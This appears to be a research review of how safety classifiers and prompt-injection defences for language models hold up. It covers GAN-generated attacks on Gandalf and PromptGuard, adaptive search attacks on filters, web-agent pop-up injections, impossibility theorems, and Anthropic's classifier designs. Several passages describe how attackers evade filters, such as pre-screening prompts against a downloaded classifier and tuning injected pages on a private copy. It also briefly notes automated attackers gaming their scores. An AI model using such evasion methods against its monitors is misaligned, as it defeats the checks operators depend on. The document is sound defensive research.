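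RelGAN's prompts were the closest to the human ones on both measures, and also the most repetitive on both. Rashid and colleagues nevertheless describe them as more diverse than Llama's, and suggest that this diversity may be why some of them got past Gandalf where Llama's failed. Only the last row of the table supports the claim of greater diversity, and it is the wrong measure because it reflects how rarely words repeat within a message, so a generator that wrote one sentence 5,000 times could still score well.

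The BLEU similarity figures are also doubtful. The paper's formula defines them as averages over pairs of prompts, which would mean that any two RelGAN prompts share almost all their word sequences. The low BERTScores make that very unlikely. The software probably compared each prompt with a whole sample of prompts at once, which gives much higher numbers.

Rashid and colleagues then plotted the prompts on a map that places texts with similar meanings close together, but they interpret the map in two incompatible ways. In their results, they say the generated prompts lie apart from the human ones and take this as a sign that the models had invented new attacks. In their discussion, they cite the same map as evidence that the GAN prompts are mostly similar to human ones, which they say explains why PromptGuard caught them. The detection rates fit the second interpretation better.

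GPT-4o rated 200 prompts from each source for grammar, spelling and clarity. Llama's prompts scored highest on grammar and spelling, above the human ones. RelGAN's were about as clear as the human prompts. SeqGAN's scored lowest on all three measures and did especially badly on grammar. Rashid and colleagues consider language quality the GANs' weakest point and propose a filter based on it.

### Results on Gandalf, level by level

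For the first test, the team took 50 random prompts from each generator, tried them on all seven levels of Gandalf and checked the replies by hand. They compared the results with those of human prompts from the test set.

| Level | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Llama's prompts did better than the human ones |
| 2 | Instruction not to reveal the password | Llama's prompts did better than the human ones |
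| 3 | Filter that removes the password from replies | Success fell to around 10%; the filter stopped GAN prompts more reliably than Llama's |
| 4 | GPT model that checks the prompt and the reply | Around 10%; RelGAN did best |
| 5 | List of forbidden words in the prompt | Around 10%; Llama's prompts did no better than the human ones |
| 6 | GPT model that blocks prompts about the password | Easier than levels 3, 4 and 5; Llama's prompts did no better than the human ones |
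| 7 | All of the above | Low for every source; Llama's prompts did better than the human ones |

Overall, Llama did slightly better than RelGAN, and RelGAN did better than SeqGAN. Level 1 doesn't test an attack, since nothing there stops the chatbot from revealing the password.

The Level 4 results are the best evidence for the threat view. The GPT model at that level works as a safety classifier, and RelGAN's prompts got past it more often than any other generator's. But the samples are small. If 5 out of 50 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 4% to 21%. If one generator had 5 successes, another would need about 14 for a standard test to find the difference statistically significant. And with seven levels, a weaker generator might easily have the highest success rate on at least one of them by chance.

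Counting hints as successes adds to the doubt. The level 4 filter checks whether a reply would reveal the password, so a vague hint could get through even when the filter was working as designed. Hints are still leaks, and enough of them may give the password away, but the aim of the game is to get the password itself. Rashid and colleagues cite RelGAN at level 4 as an example of a high success rate against a state-of-the-art defence. That description is generous for a rate of around 10% that counts hints as successes.

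### GPT-4o and PromptGuard

The second test used 200 prompts from each source against GPT-4o, whose only defence was an instruction to protect the password. Human prompts succeeded just over 20% of the time, Llama's 18%, RelGAN's 9% and SeqGAN's less than 5%. These samples are large enough to show that Llama's prompts were better than RelGAN's, but too small to show that human prompts were better than Llama's.

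GPT-4o received each prompt inside a longer request that also asked it to assess the prompt's grammar and clarity. A real chatbot would receive the prompt as an ordinary message, and might be easier or harder to fool.

A success rate of 9% matters if a company's chatbot has no other protection. But anyone can download the GAN's source material, the Mosscap prompts, for free, and a random prompt from the cleaned test set worked against GPT-4o more than twice as often as one of RelGAN's. Training a GAN on the Mosscap prompts makes sense only if the new prompts get past a filter that recognises the old ones.

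The third test, against PromptGuard, directly addresses that question. In the table below, a label of either jailbreak or injection counts as a detection. Nobody tested the same prompts against both PromptGuard and GPT-4o, so the last column is a rough estimate of how many out of 5,000 would get past PromptGuard and also fool GPT-4o, assuming the two outcomes are independent.

| Source | Fooled GPT-4o | Flagged by PromptGuard | Estimated to beat both, per 5,000 |
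|---|---|---|---|
| Human prompts | Over 20% | 99.16% | At least 8 |
| Llama | 18% | 93.75% | 56 |
| RelGAN | 9% | 99.19% | 4 |
| SeqGAN | Under 5% | 99.57% | 1 or none |

PromptGuard caught RelGAN's prompts as often as human ones, and SeqGAN's slightly more often. If the GANs produced new kinds of attack, the novelty didn't help the prompts evade detection here. Prompts from Llama, the small language model, got through about seven times as often as the human ones, so one cheap generator did produce attacks that this fixed classifier was worse at recognising.

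Rashid and colleagues point out that an attacker can download PromptGuard, run prompts through it in private and send only the ones it misses. That would leave about 40 of RelGAN's 5,000 prompts. The estimate in the table may still be too high, because the prompts PromptGuard misses probably look least like attacks, and some may be too garbled to work as attacks. An attacker who screens prompts this way would still do much better with Llama.

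In their abstract, Rashid and colleagues present PromptGuard as the exception among the defences they tested. They make a broader claim in their conclusion, where they call the GANs "equally dangerous against many current adversarial prompt detection systems". It's hard to see which systems they mean, because GPT-4o had no detection system in front of it and the filters in Gandalf stopped most prompts from every source.

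### How much the 99% figure tells us

PromptGuard's detection rates come without a false positive rate. Rashid and colleagues gave it no harmless messages and left that test for future work.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, has since filled part of this gap by testing 15 injection detectors, including the same first version of PromptGuard. PromptGuard wrongly flagged 5.8% of 7,504 ordinary passages from emails, web pages and software documentation. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, it flagged 31.9% of the harmless data returned by the agent's tools, such as calendar entries and payment confirmations. If an operator stopped every task with a flagged output, more than half of the tasks would fail. On τ-bench, a similar set of customer service tasks, it flagged only 4.8% of the harmless outputs.

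None of this text resembles what people type into a chatbot. Meta's own evaluation in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) comes closer, because it used real jailbreak prompts and harmless ones that PromptGuard had not been trained on. PromptGuard caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless prompts. For the GAN experiment, the most useful comparison would be harmless messages about passwords, such as a customer's question about how to reset one. If PromptGuard flags those too, its 99% partly reflects a tendency to flag messages about passwords in general.

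Liu's results also show how much PromptGuard's detection rate depends on the kind of attack. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 9.5% of injected tool outputs in one AgentDojo test and 1.5% in another that used different attack templates. Both tests used static attacks. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, PromptGuard caught 71.4% of a different set of injections at the same false positive rate.

The low figures don't contradict the 99%, because injections hidden in tool outputs are harder to detect than a player openly asking for a password. Liu concludes that detectors do well on text in the same form as their training data. PromptGuard may have been trained on prompts much like Mosscap's, but Liu found enough published training data to check for overlap in only two detectors, and PromptGuard was not one of them.

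This makes the GANs' failure look worse, because they didn't get past a classifier that ordinary attacks beat easily in other settings. It also limits what we can infer about other fixed classifiers from PromptGuard's success, since the test used a kind of attack it was already good at catching. Meta has also replaced that version with a 2025 successor, which comes in two sizes. The larger model flagged 0.1% of Liu's ordinary passages and 0.6% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, and it caught 69.4% and 78.8% of the injections in the two AgentDojo tests. Rashid and colleagues did not test it.

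### J-SeqGAN

In *A Novel Black-Box Evaluation Method for Large Language Models*, Truong, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic result with an even simpler set-up. Their system, J-SeqGAN, is a version of SeqGAN that takes two to three hours to train. It learned from ordinary questions rather than old attacks and got no feedback from the models it would attack. The team used its output in 175 attempts to make three language models answer harmful requests. They count 62 successes, 100 failures and 13 errors, and report a success rate of 38.3% excluding the errors (62 out of 162).

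The rows of their results table add up to 105 failures, which would make the rate 37.1%. That difference is small, but the results vary widely between models. The rows total 36 successes in 74 scored attempts for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 17 in 47 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 9 in 46 for Microsoft's Phi. Phi's rate is therefore about 20%, but a second table in the paper gives its average as 23.4%. Gemini was the easiest target and got the most attempts, so the overall rate depends partly on how the team divided its attempts.

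The paper doesn't show how much the GAN contributed. Truong and colleagues combined its output with elements they designed by hand, but they report no runs using those elements alone or with random words in place of the GAN's output. If the attack had also succeeded 35% of the time with random words, the GAN would have added almost nothing, but if that rate had been 5%, the GAN would have been responsible for most of the effect.

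The attempts also covered only three harmful requests, one of which has obvious legitimate uses. That request had the highest success rate in the study, 20 out of 25 on Gemini. A model might answer it fairly often without any attack, so the missing comparison matters most for this request. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether each reply was harmful, so it graded its own replies as well as those of the other two models.

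Truong and colleagues rate the practical danger of their method as high because it is inexpensive, automatic and needs no access to the target's internals. Those properties alone do not make a method dangerous, since a long list of random words would share them. Truong and colleagues also tested language models rather than separate safety classifiers, so their results mostly concern trained refusals. The results do not show how many of these prompts a PromptGuard-style filter in front of the same models would have stopped.

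### Cheap generators for defenders

Cheap generators can help defenders too. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a GAN-inspired training loop. A generator writes prompts to get past a safety classifier, and the classifier then trains on the ones it got wrong. In the next round, the generator has to find prompts that the improved classifier gets wrong.

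A company can run this loop on its own classifier with unlimited attempts, which an outside attacker usually can't do with a hosted chatbot. Unlike RelGAN and J-SeqGAN, the generator in the loop also gets feedback from the classifier it is meant to evade.

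## The view that no fixed classifier withstands an attacker who adapts

PromptGuard caught more than 99% of the GANs' prompts, but the GANs never learned from its classifications. People who think no fixed classifier can withstand an adaptive attacker consider this more important than the detection rate. If a company leaves its classifier unchanged, an attacker can study it and keep searching until something gets past. A high score against older attacks would then be weak evidence that the classifier will stop new ones.

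### The order of moves

The strictest form of the argument uses a game with only two styles of attack, A and B, and a classifier that can cover only one of them.

| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier covers A | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Classifier covers B | Succeeds | Blocked |

If the defender commits to covering attack style A and the attacker knows it, the attacker uses style B and always wins. Committing to B is no better. The defender's best option is to choose at random and keep the choice hidden. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier covers A. An attack in style A succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and an attack in style B succeeds with probability *p*. The attacker picks the style more likely to succeed, so the defender should set *p* to one half, which limits the attacker's success rate to one half.

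This protection doesn't last if the attacker can try again. If the defender draws once and keeps the result, an attacker who tries A and fails knows that B will work. If the defender draws again before every attempt, the attacker learns nothing from a failure, but the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1/2)^*n*, or about 97% after five.

Better coverage helps less than it seems to, because the detection rate is an average over all styles of attack, while an attacker needs only the style that the classifier covers worst. If there are 100 styles and a classifier covers 99 of them, its detection rate is 99% on a static test set with equal numbers of each style. An attacker who knows the missing style succeeds on the first try. One who doesn't know it and tries the styles in random order needs about 50 tries on average.

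The game assumes that a gap always exists. A classifier could close every gap by blocking all text, but users will accept only a limited rate of false positives. It can't cover every attack within that limit if some attacks look just like ordinary messages. The game also lets the attacker try without using any resources, which no real attacker can do.

### Spam filters and image classifiers

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues formulated the problem mathematically in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), which deals mainly with spam. In their game, every change to a message carries a penalty, so the spammer looks for the changes that get the message delivered with the smallest total penalty. The researchers worked out this best response to a simple statistical filter, then built a filter that anticipates it. They also limited the total penalty the spammer could accept, a constraint that many later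 studies dropped.

About ten years later, researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image's pixels could make a neural network mislabel it. Many of the defences that others proposed failed against attacks designed for them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven worked largely by making gradients useless to standard attacks, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, although the designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

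One method that did better trains the classifier, at every step, on attacks optimised against its current version. Nasr and colleagues accept that this produced meaningful robustness in image classifiers, though only to the kinds of attack used in training. So a fixed classifier can keep some of its accuracy against an adaptive attacker, at least when there is an agreed limit on what the attacker may change.

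*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts jailbreaks with attacks in image research. Image researchers commonly limit an attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, so a defender knows what to train against and can use a program to search for the worst case. A jailbreak can be any text, and researchers have no formal definition of the harmful output it is supposed to produce. People also still find stronger attacks on language models than programs do. A defender therefore can't train against the whole range of attacks or be confident that a test has found the worst one.

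### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The main evidence about language models comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defences of four kinds: added instructions, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

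All the attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing a prompt, scoring the result, keeping what looks promising and trying again. They differ in who or what does the proposing:

- Gradient attacks use the model's weights to choose changes. Nasr and colleagues used this method against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack. The model saw the result of each attempt and its score, and had five attempts per session. The team ran 32 sessions for each case and trained the model on the results.
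- The search program kept a pool of earlier attempts, and a language model rewrote the better ones. It could make up to 800 queries per case.
- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Automated attackers sometimes learned to raise their score without achieving the goal, so the team checked all the attacks by hand.

The result for MELON closely matches the game. This defence runs an AI agent twice and compares its actions, and it relies on the attacker not knowing how the second run works. With Meta's Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, the search program succeeded in 76% of cases without being told about the defence and in 95% when given a full description of it.

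The best-known result, a rise in attack success from 1% with static attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones, needs careful interpretation. The 1% is for Spotlighting, a defence that marks text in the prompt so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material. It was measured on a model already trained to resist injections, against which static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate with Spotlighting rose from 28% to 99%, which is still a large rise, but the defence was hardly working even against static attacks.

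OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. With Spotlighting, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 47% under adaptive attacks, compared with 75% without Spotlighting. Spotlighting therefore seems to have added some robustness on GPT-5 Mini, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this type add none. They expect a larger budget to raise the success rate on this model too.

Attackers had their clearest success in the competition, where at least one person succeeded in every challenge. On 29 cases that both the participants and the search program attempted, the participants collectively succeeded in all 29 and the program in 69%. This compares a large group with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 cases, and one of them beat the program by succeeding in 75%.

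### Results for the four filters

The four filters in the study are the closest match to the safety classifiers discussed here. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo, where an attack counts as a success if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

| Filter | Static attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attacks, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries to succeed, Gemini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
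|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 | 39% |

The PromptGuard in this table is the 2025 version, not the one in the GAN experiment. Neither it nor Model Armor made much difference to static or adaptive attacks on Gemini, so their results reflect weak filters more than a gap between the two kinds of testing. PIGuard is the filter whose static score was misleading, because it stopped every static attack on Gemini but failed against 71% of adaptive ones.

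PIGuard was also the hardest of the four to beat, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Protect AI's filter reduced ordinary task completion just as much and gave less protection. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this small amount of robustness if they were tuned to a tolerable false positive rate. They also note that many successful injections contain nothing obviously harmful, so a filter couldn't flag them without flagging more ordinary text. The two-by-two game assumes this tradeoff, and these results are some evidence for it.

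That evidence concerns prompt injection. Only two of the twelve defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and neither was a filter. Jailbreaks usually involve a dangerous subject that a classifier can learn to recognise, so the failure of these four filters is weak evidence that a classifier trained on such a subject would fail as badly.

In the competition, 9.3% of submissions against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter, and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in place. PromptGuard probably didn't help the attackers. Different people attempted the two challenges with different amounts of effort, and some submitted the same kind of prompt many times, so the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of how well a filter works.

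### Stacking filters

Combining several filters lets fewer attacks through, but it may not stop an attacker who adapts. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. An adaptive attacker needs just one prompt from that 1%, and can look for it directly with a search program that uses both filters' responses. The misses may also overlap, since PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's filter are all small classifiers that their developers trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks.

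Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through when several filters were combined, and conclude that stacking filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. They don't give success rates for the combinations or say how many queries the attacks needed, so stacking may have slowed the attacks a lot or hardly at all. They still think filters are worth using against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

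### Comparisons from 2026

Later experiments mostly show that static tests overstate how well defences work, though the size of the overstatement varies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences with two small language models. For each defence, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, an openly available model from Alibaba, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

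The two figures come from different sets of cases. He et al. ran the static attacks on 420 cases but could run the adaptive ones on only 40. They chose those 40 because the unprotected model was already vulnerable on them. Some of the rise would have appeared without any defence. On the unprotected Qwen model, the best static attack succeeded about 46% of the time and the best adaptive attack 57.5%.

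Averages over all the attacks are easier to compare, because on the unprotected model they are nearly the same for both kinds of attack. The last row is RETA, a defence that He and colleagues developed themselves:

| Defence, on Qwen3-4B | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
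| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard stopped nine out of ten static attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it gave no measurable protection against adaptive ones. It had done better against Nasr and colleagues' search program. The difference may lie in how strictly each team ran the filter, since a filter that blocks more harmless text usually blocks more attacks too. In the earlier study, PIGuard disrupted about half of the agent's ordinary work, while here the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks with PIGuard than without it.

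MetaSecAlign and RETA both lose much less than the two filters. Neither is a classifier; their developers trained the agent's own model to ignore injected instructions, and RETA also makes the model check each action against what the user asked for. RETA kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%, but its worst result, 7.5%, is 3 successes in 40 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. Its developers also chose the attacks and the budgets, which were at most 260 queries per case where they counted queries. RETA is still the best candidate in these studies for a fixed defence that holds up, but independent researchers need to test it with their own attacks.

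Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested two types of agent that browse websites for a user. One sees only screenshots, and the other also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. The researchers built imitation web pages, each containing a misleading pop-up. A language model then revised each page using the defence's responses, testing at most ten versions, including the original. The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both types of agent.

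Adaptation explains only a small part of that 92%. Averaging the paper's results for the same pages before any revision gives about 81% for agents with the extra list and 78% for agents with screenshots alone. Most of the defences had already failed against a fixed attack that was new to them. Several of them had cut the success rate to nearly zero on an older collection of pop-ups, so they failed here because they could not recognise unfamiliar attacks.

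Adapting the attack made a large difference against the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard, which checks screenshots, held the fixed attack to a 15.9% success rate on agents with the extra list, but the revised pages raised the rate to 80.6%. On agents with screenshots alone, it rose from 24.3% to 78.3%. SnapGuard's early success was partly luck, since nearly all its alarms came from a single visual measurement that the original pages happened to trigger. DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, did best on agents with the extra list, where the attack's success rate rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%. But on those agents it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs.

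The attacker doesn't always need access to the system it wants to attack. Zhang and colleagues tuned pages against one agent, then used them on two agents built on other models, behind the same defences. The pages still succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time, depending on the agent. An attacker could tune a page on a private copy and send only the finished page to the real target.

*AutoDojo* (2026), another test for AI agents, shows that low success rates for static attacks can be misleading. The PIGuard defence cut the success of static attacks to 0.0% on every model, but new attacks generated in response to the defences had some success against most of those that had stopped the static ones. A low rate can also have nothing to do with the defence, since static attacks on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all. AutoDojo's attacks did worse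 than the static ones against the weakest defences, because its rules required every new attack to differ from the old ones that already worked.

### Defences that seemed to hold

Some developers report that their classifiers survived adaptive attacks. *SelfGrader* (2026) introduces a jailbreak detector that stayed stable under several of them, including one aimed at the detector itself. In the same tests, one attack apparently got 93% of its prompts past Prompt Guard. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and then analyses it with other tools. When its developers reworded jailbreaks to look less like the stored ones, the comparison missed more of them, but the whole system caught slightly more than before.

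The GuardrailAgent test is weaker than it sounds because the attacker reworded prompts against only one part of the system. In the two-by-two game, the attacker adapted to a defender who covers A and was then tested against one who covers both A and B. In a stronger test, the attacker would have revised each prompt based on the whole system's verdict.

An attack tailored to a defence can fail for reasons that have little to do with that defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method that protects agents from injections, reports an adaptive attack that learns from its successes but got no useful signal to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. A more persistent attacker, or one who started from a better prompt, might have succeeded.

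One successful attack is enough to prove that a defence can fail, even after a hundred unsuccessful ones. But the claim that no fixed classifier withstands adaptation is hard to prove, since it covers classifiers that nobody has built yet. The experiments support a narrower claim, that most fixed defences have failed when capable people seriously tried to break them.

### What theory rules out

Two theoretical papers try to show that some filtering problems have no solution. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that must judge a chatbot's output by its meaning. A chatbot can write computer programs, and a classic result in computer science is that no general procedure can correctly predict the behaviour of every program. A filter that must decide whether each program is harmful will therefore get some wrong or never reach an answer.

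The impossibility theorem assumes that programs can be any length and run for any amount of time, and that the filter must be right about every one. Antivirus software faces the same limit and still catches a great deal of malware. A cautious filter can also block any program it can't analyse, though it will then block many harmless ones. The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but it doesn't limit the detection rate for attacks that people actually attempt.

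Glukhov and colleagues make another argument that depends less on abstract computation. A user may be able to split a forbidden question into harmless ones and combine the answers. A filter that judges each answer separately would judge every one correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. But the user must know how to divide the question and combine the answers, which may take much of the expertise they hoped to get from the chatbot.

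Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the fact that filters usually use much less computing power than the chatbots they protect. Cryptographers have designed puzzles that take a set amount of time to solve, even for someone with many computers. Suppose a filter has one second to examine a prompt and the chatbot has a minute. The chatbot could read a message locked in a 30-second puzzle, but the filter could not. Ball and colleagues use this idea to prove that, for some language models, there are harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the output is too hard to compute.

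The proof assumes that the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the chatbot has more computing power than the filter. It shows that vulnerable models can exist, but not that current chatbots would solve such a puzzle and act on its contents, or that attackers commonly work this way. It also doesn't cover filters that read the chatbot's internal activity, as some of the classifiers built by Cunningham and colleagues do.

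Neither theorem depends on the filter staying fixed, so if they ruled out useful static classifiers in practice, they would rule out frequently retrained ones too. They are reasons to doubt that any outside filter can be perfect, but they don't show whether a company benefits from continually updating its classifier.

### What breaking a defence costs

The most common objection to this view is that few operators ask whether a defence can fail at all, which is what Nasr and colleagues tested. Operators usually want to know how many attackers will give up, how long the others will need and whether anyone will notice them. A classifier that takes an expert two hours to bypass is useful if someone checks for attacks every twenty minutes, although a test without a time limit would count it as broken.

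Rando and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that lowering the probability of failure may be enough. They agree that layers of safeguards have clearly protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't easily test complicated, secret systems, and that better average results can hide a worst case that has hardly changed. As models become more capable, a rare successful attack could do more damage.

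In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one, so the filters made the attacker's work roughly 1.6 to 3.5 times as long. These medians exclude attacks that failed after 800 queries, which makes the filters, particularly PIGuard, look easier to beat than they were. The choice of model mattered more than most of the filters did. GPT-5 Mini with no filter took a median of 58 queries and resisted a quarter of the attacks.

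A few dozen queries is not much, even if a company suspends accounts that trigger too many flags. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if someone can break it in a day on a cluster of graphics processors, and by that standard all four filters fail. But each search used a large commercial model to write its prompts and received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a user of a hosted chatbot wouldn't normally see.

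The web-agent experiment suggests that information can matter more than budget. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most ten tries per page, and their attacker still beat SnapGuard most of the time, so large budgets can't explain all the failures. The attacker had a description of how SnapGuard works and received its detection report after each try. An operator who wants to know how many attempts an attack on its own system would take has to test it with the information that its real attackers can get.

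## The view that maintained classifiers are worth having

People who defend maintained classifiers, many of whom build them for AI companies, point out that an operator can act while an attacker is still searching. They accept that a capable attacker may eventually get past any filter, but they still want one because it can make attacks slow and expensive, and because failed attempts leave a record. The operator can use that record to retrain the filter, limit an account's queries or suspend the account.

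A rough calculation shows why the number of attempts matters so much to them. The search program in *The Attacker Moves Second* needed a median of 46 queries to beat the toughest of the four filters. Suppose every query raised a flag, and each flag gave the operator a 5% chance of noticing the attack and closing the account. The account would stay open through all 46 queries only about 9% of the time (0.95^46), compared with 95% of the time for an attacker who needed one query.

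The view also depends on what the attacker wants. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject. They reason that someone without scientific training would need many detailed answers to make a weapon, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. They offer a simplified model, only as an illustration, in which the work is a chain of steps, each with a 60% chance of a detailed answer and a 40% chance of a partial one. If partial answers were useless, an attacker would get through ten steps about 0.6% of the time. But the model assumes that the steps are independent, and a real attacker could ask again about a step that failed.

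### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. In one published example, the classifier should allow explanations of household chemicals and block help with purifying restricted ones.

A language model without safety training writes questions covering every category in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The developers translate and reword the examples to add variety. They also ask a model to write new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreaks, and mix in harmless conversations collected from contractors.

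When a new threat appears, staff can update the classifier quickly by editing the rules and generating fresh training data, without first collecting thousands of real examples. The rules about harmless content matter as much as the others because they teach the classifier what not to block. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers and those trained on more data caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. But the generated attacks start from techniques somebody has already described, so they may not cover a new technique.

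### The 2025 trial

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their first version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

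None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five. The participants still earned $95,000 in total, so the system was far from perfect.

The prototype was also far from usable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more tolerant version, aimed only at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks, including 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the training data. This version cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to less than 5%.

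The tolerant version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. When the team extended the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

The 2025 results therefore come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking one that refused too many requests to be sold, while the one that customers could tolerate faced only automated attacks. Cunningham and colleagues later closed this gap by having people attack an older-style pair of classifiers, with thresholds set to refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The attackers found four universal jailbreaks, each after an average of 27 hours of work.

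### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues then built three more systems, and paid attackers tried each one. In the table, an attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The table shows computing use relative to the older pair.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing | Ordinary traffic refused |
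|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair: one classifier for prompts, one for replies | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe in the final version is a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot computes anyway while it writes. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

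Training a probe to score a conversation as it unfolds is difficult because each training label covers the whole conversation. If two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest, so the harmless opening counts for little. They also average the probe's output over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

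The probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two values, before the sigmoid, like this:

*z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier*

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined value is 0.65, which corresponds to a score of about 0.66. The combination works better than either part alone, partly because the two make different mistakes. Two classifiers from the same developers shared more of their mistakes, and pairing them helped less.

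Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. This is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that the final version is harder to beat. At the older pair's rate, we would expect three or four in 198,000 attempts, and would see one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

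The reduction in computation is much clearer. If the older pair added about as much computation as the 2025 system did, the final version adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older pair in their own table refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. The 0.05% also comes from a month in which the system ran silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, so it measures how many ordinary queries would have triggered a refusal but not how users would have reacted.

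### What companies deploy now

Anthropic uses this two-stage design in its current products. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has a probe that screens all traffic for dangerous cybersecurity requests and escalates suspicious conversations to a trained classifier, according to NeuralTrust, a security company. Anyone can use the model to find flaws in source code, since programmers need to do this with their own work. The safeguards still block searching compiled programs for flaws, which is more useful to attackers, but professional defenders can apply to have such blocks lifted.

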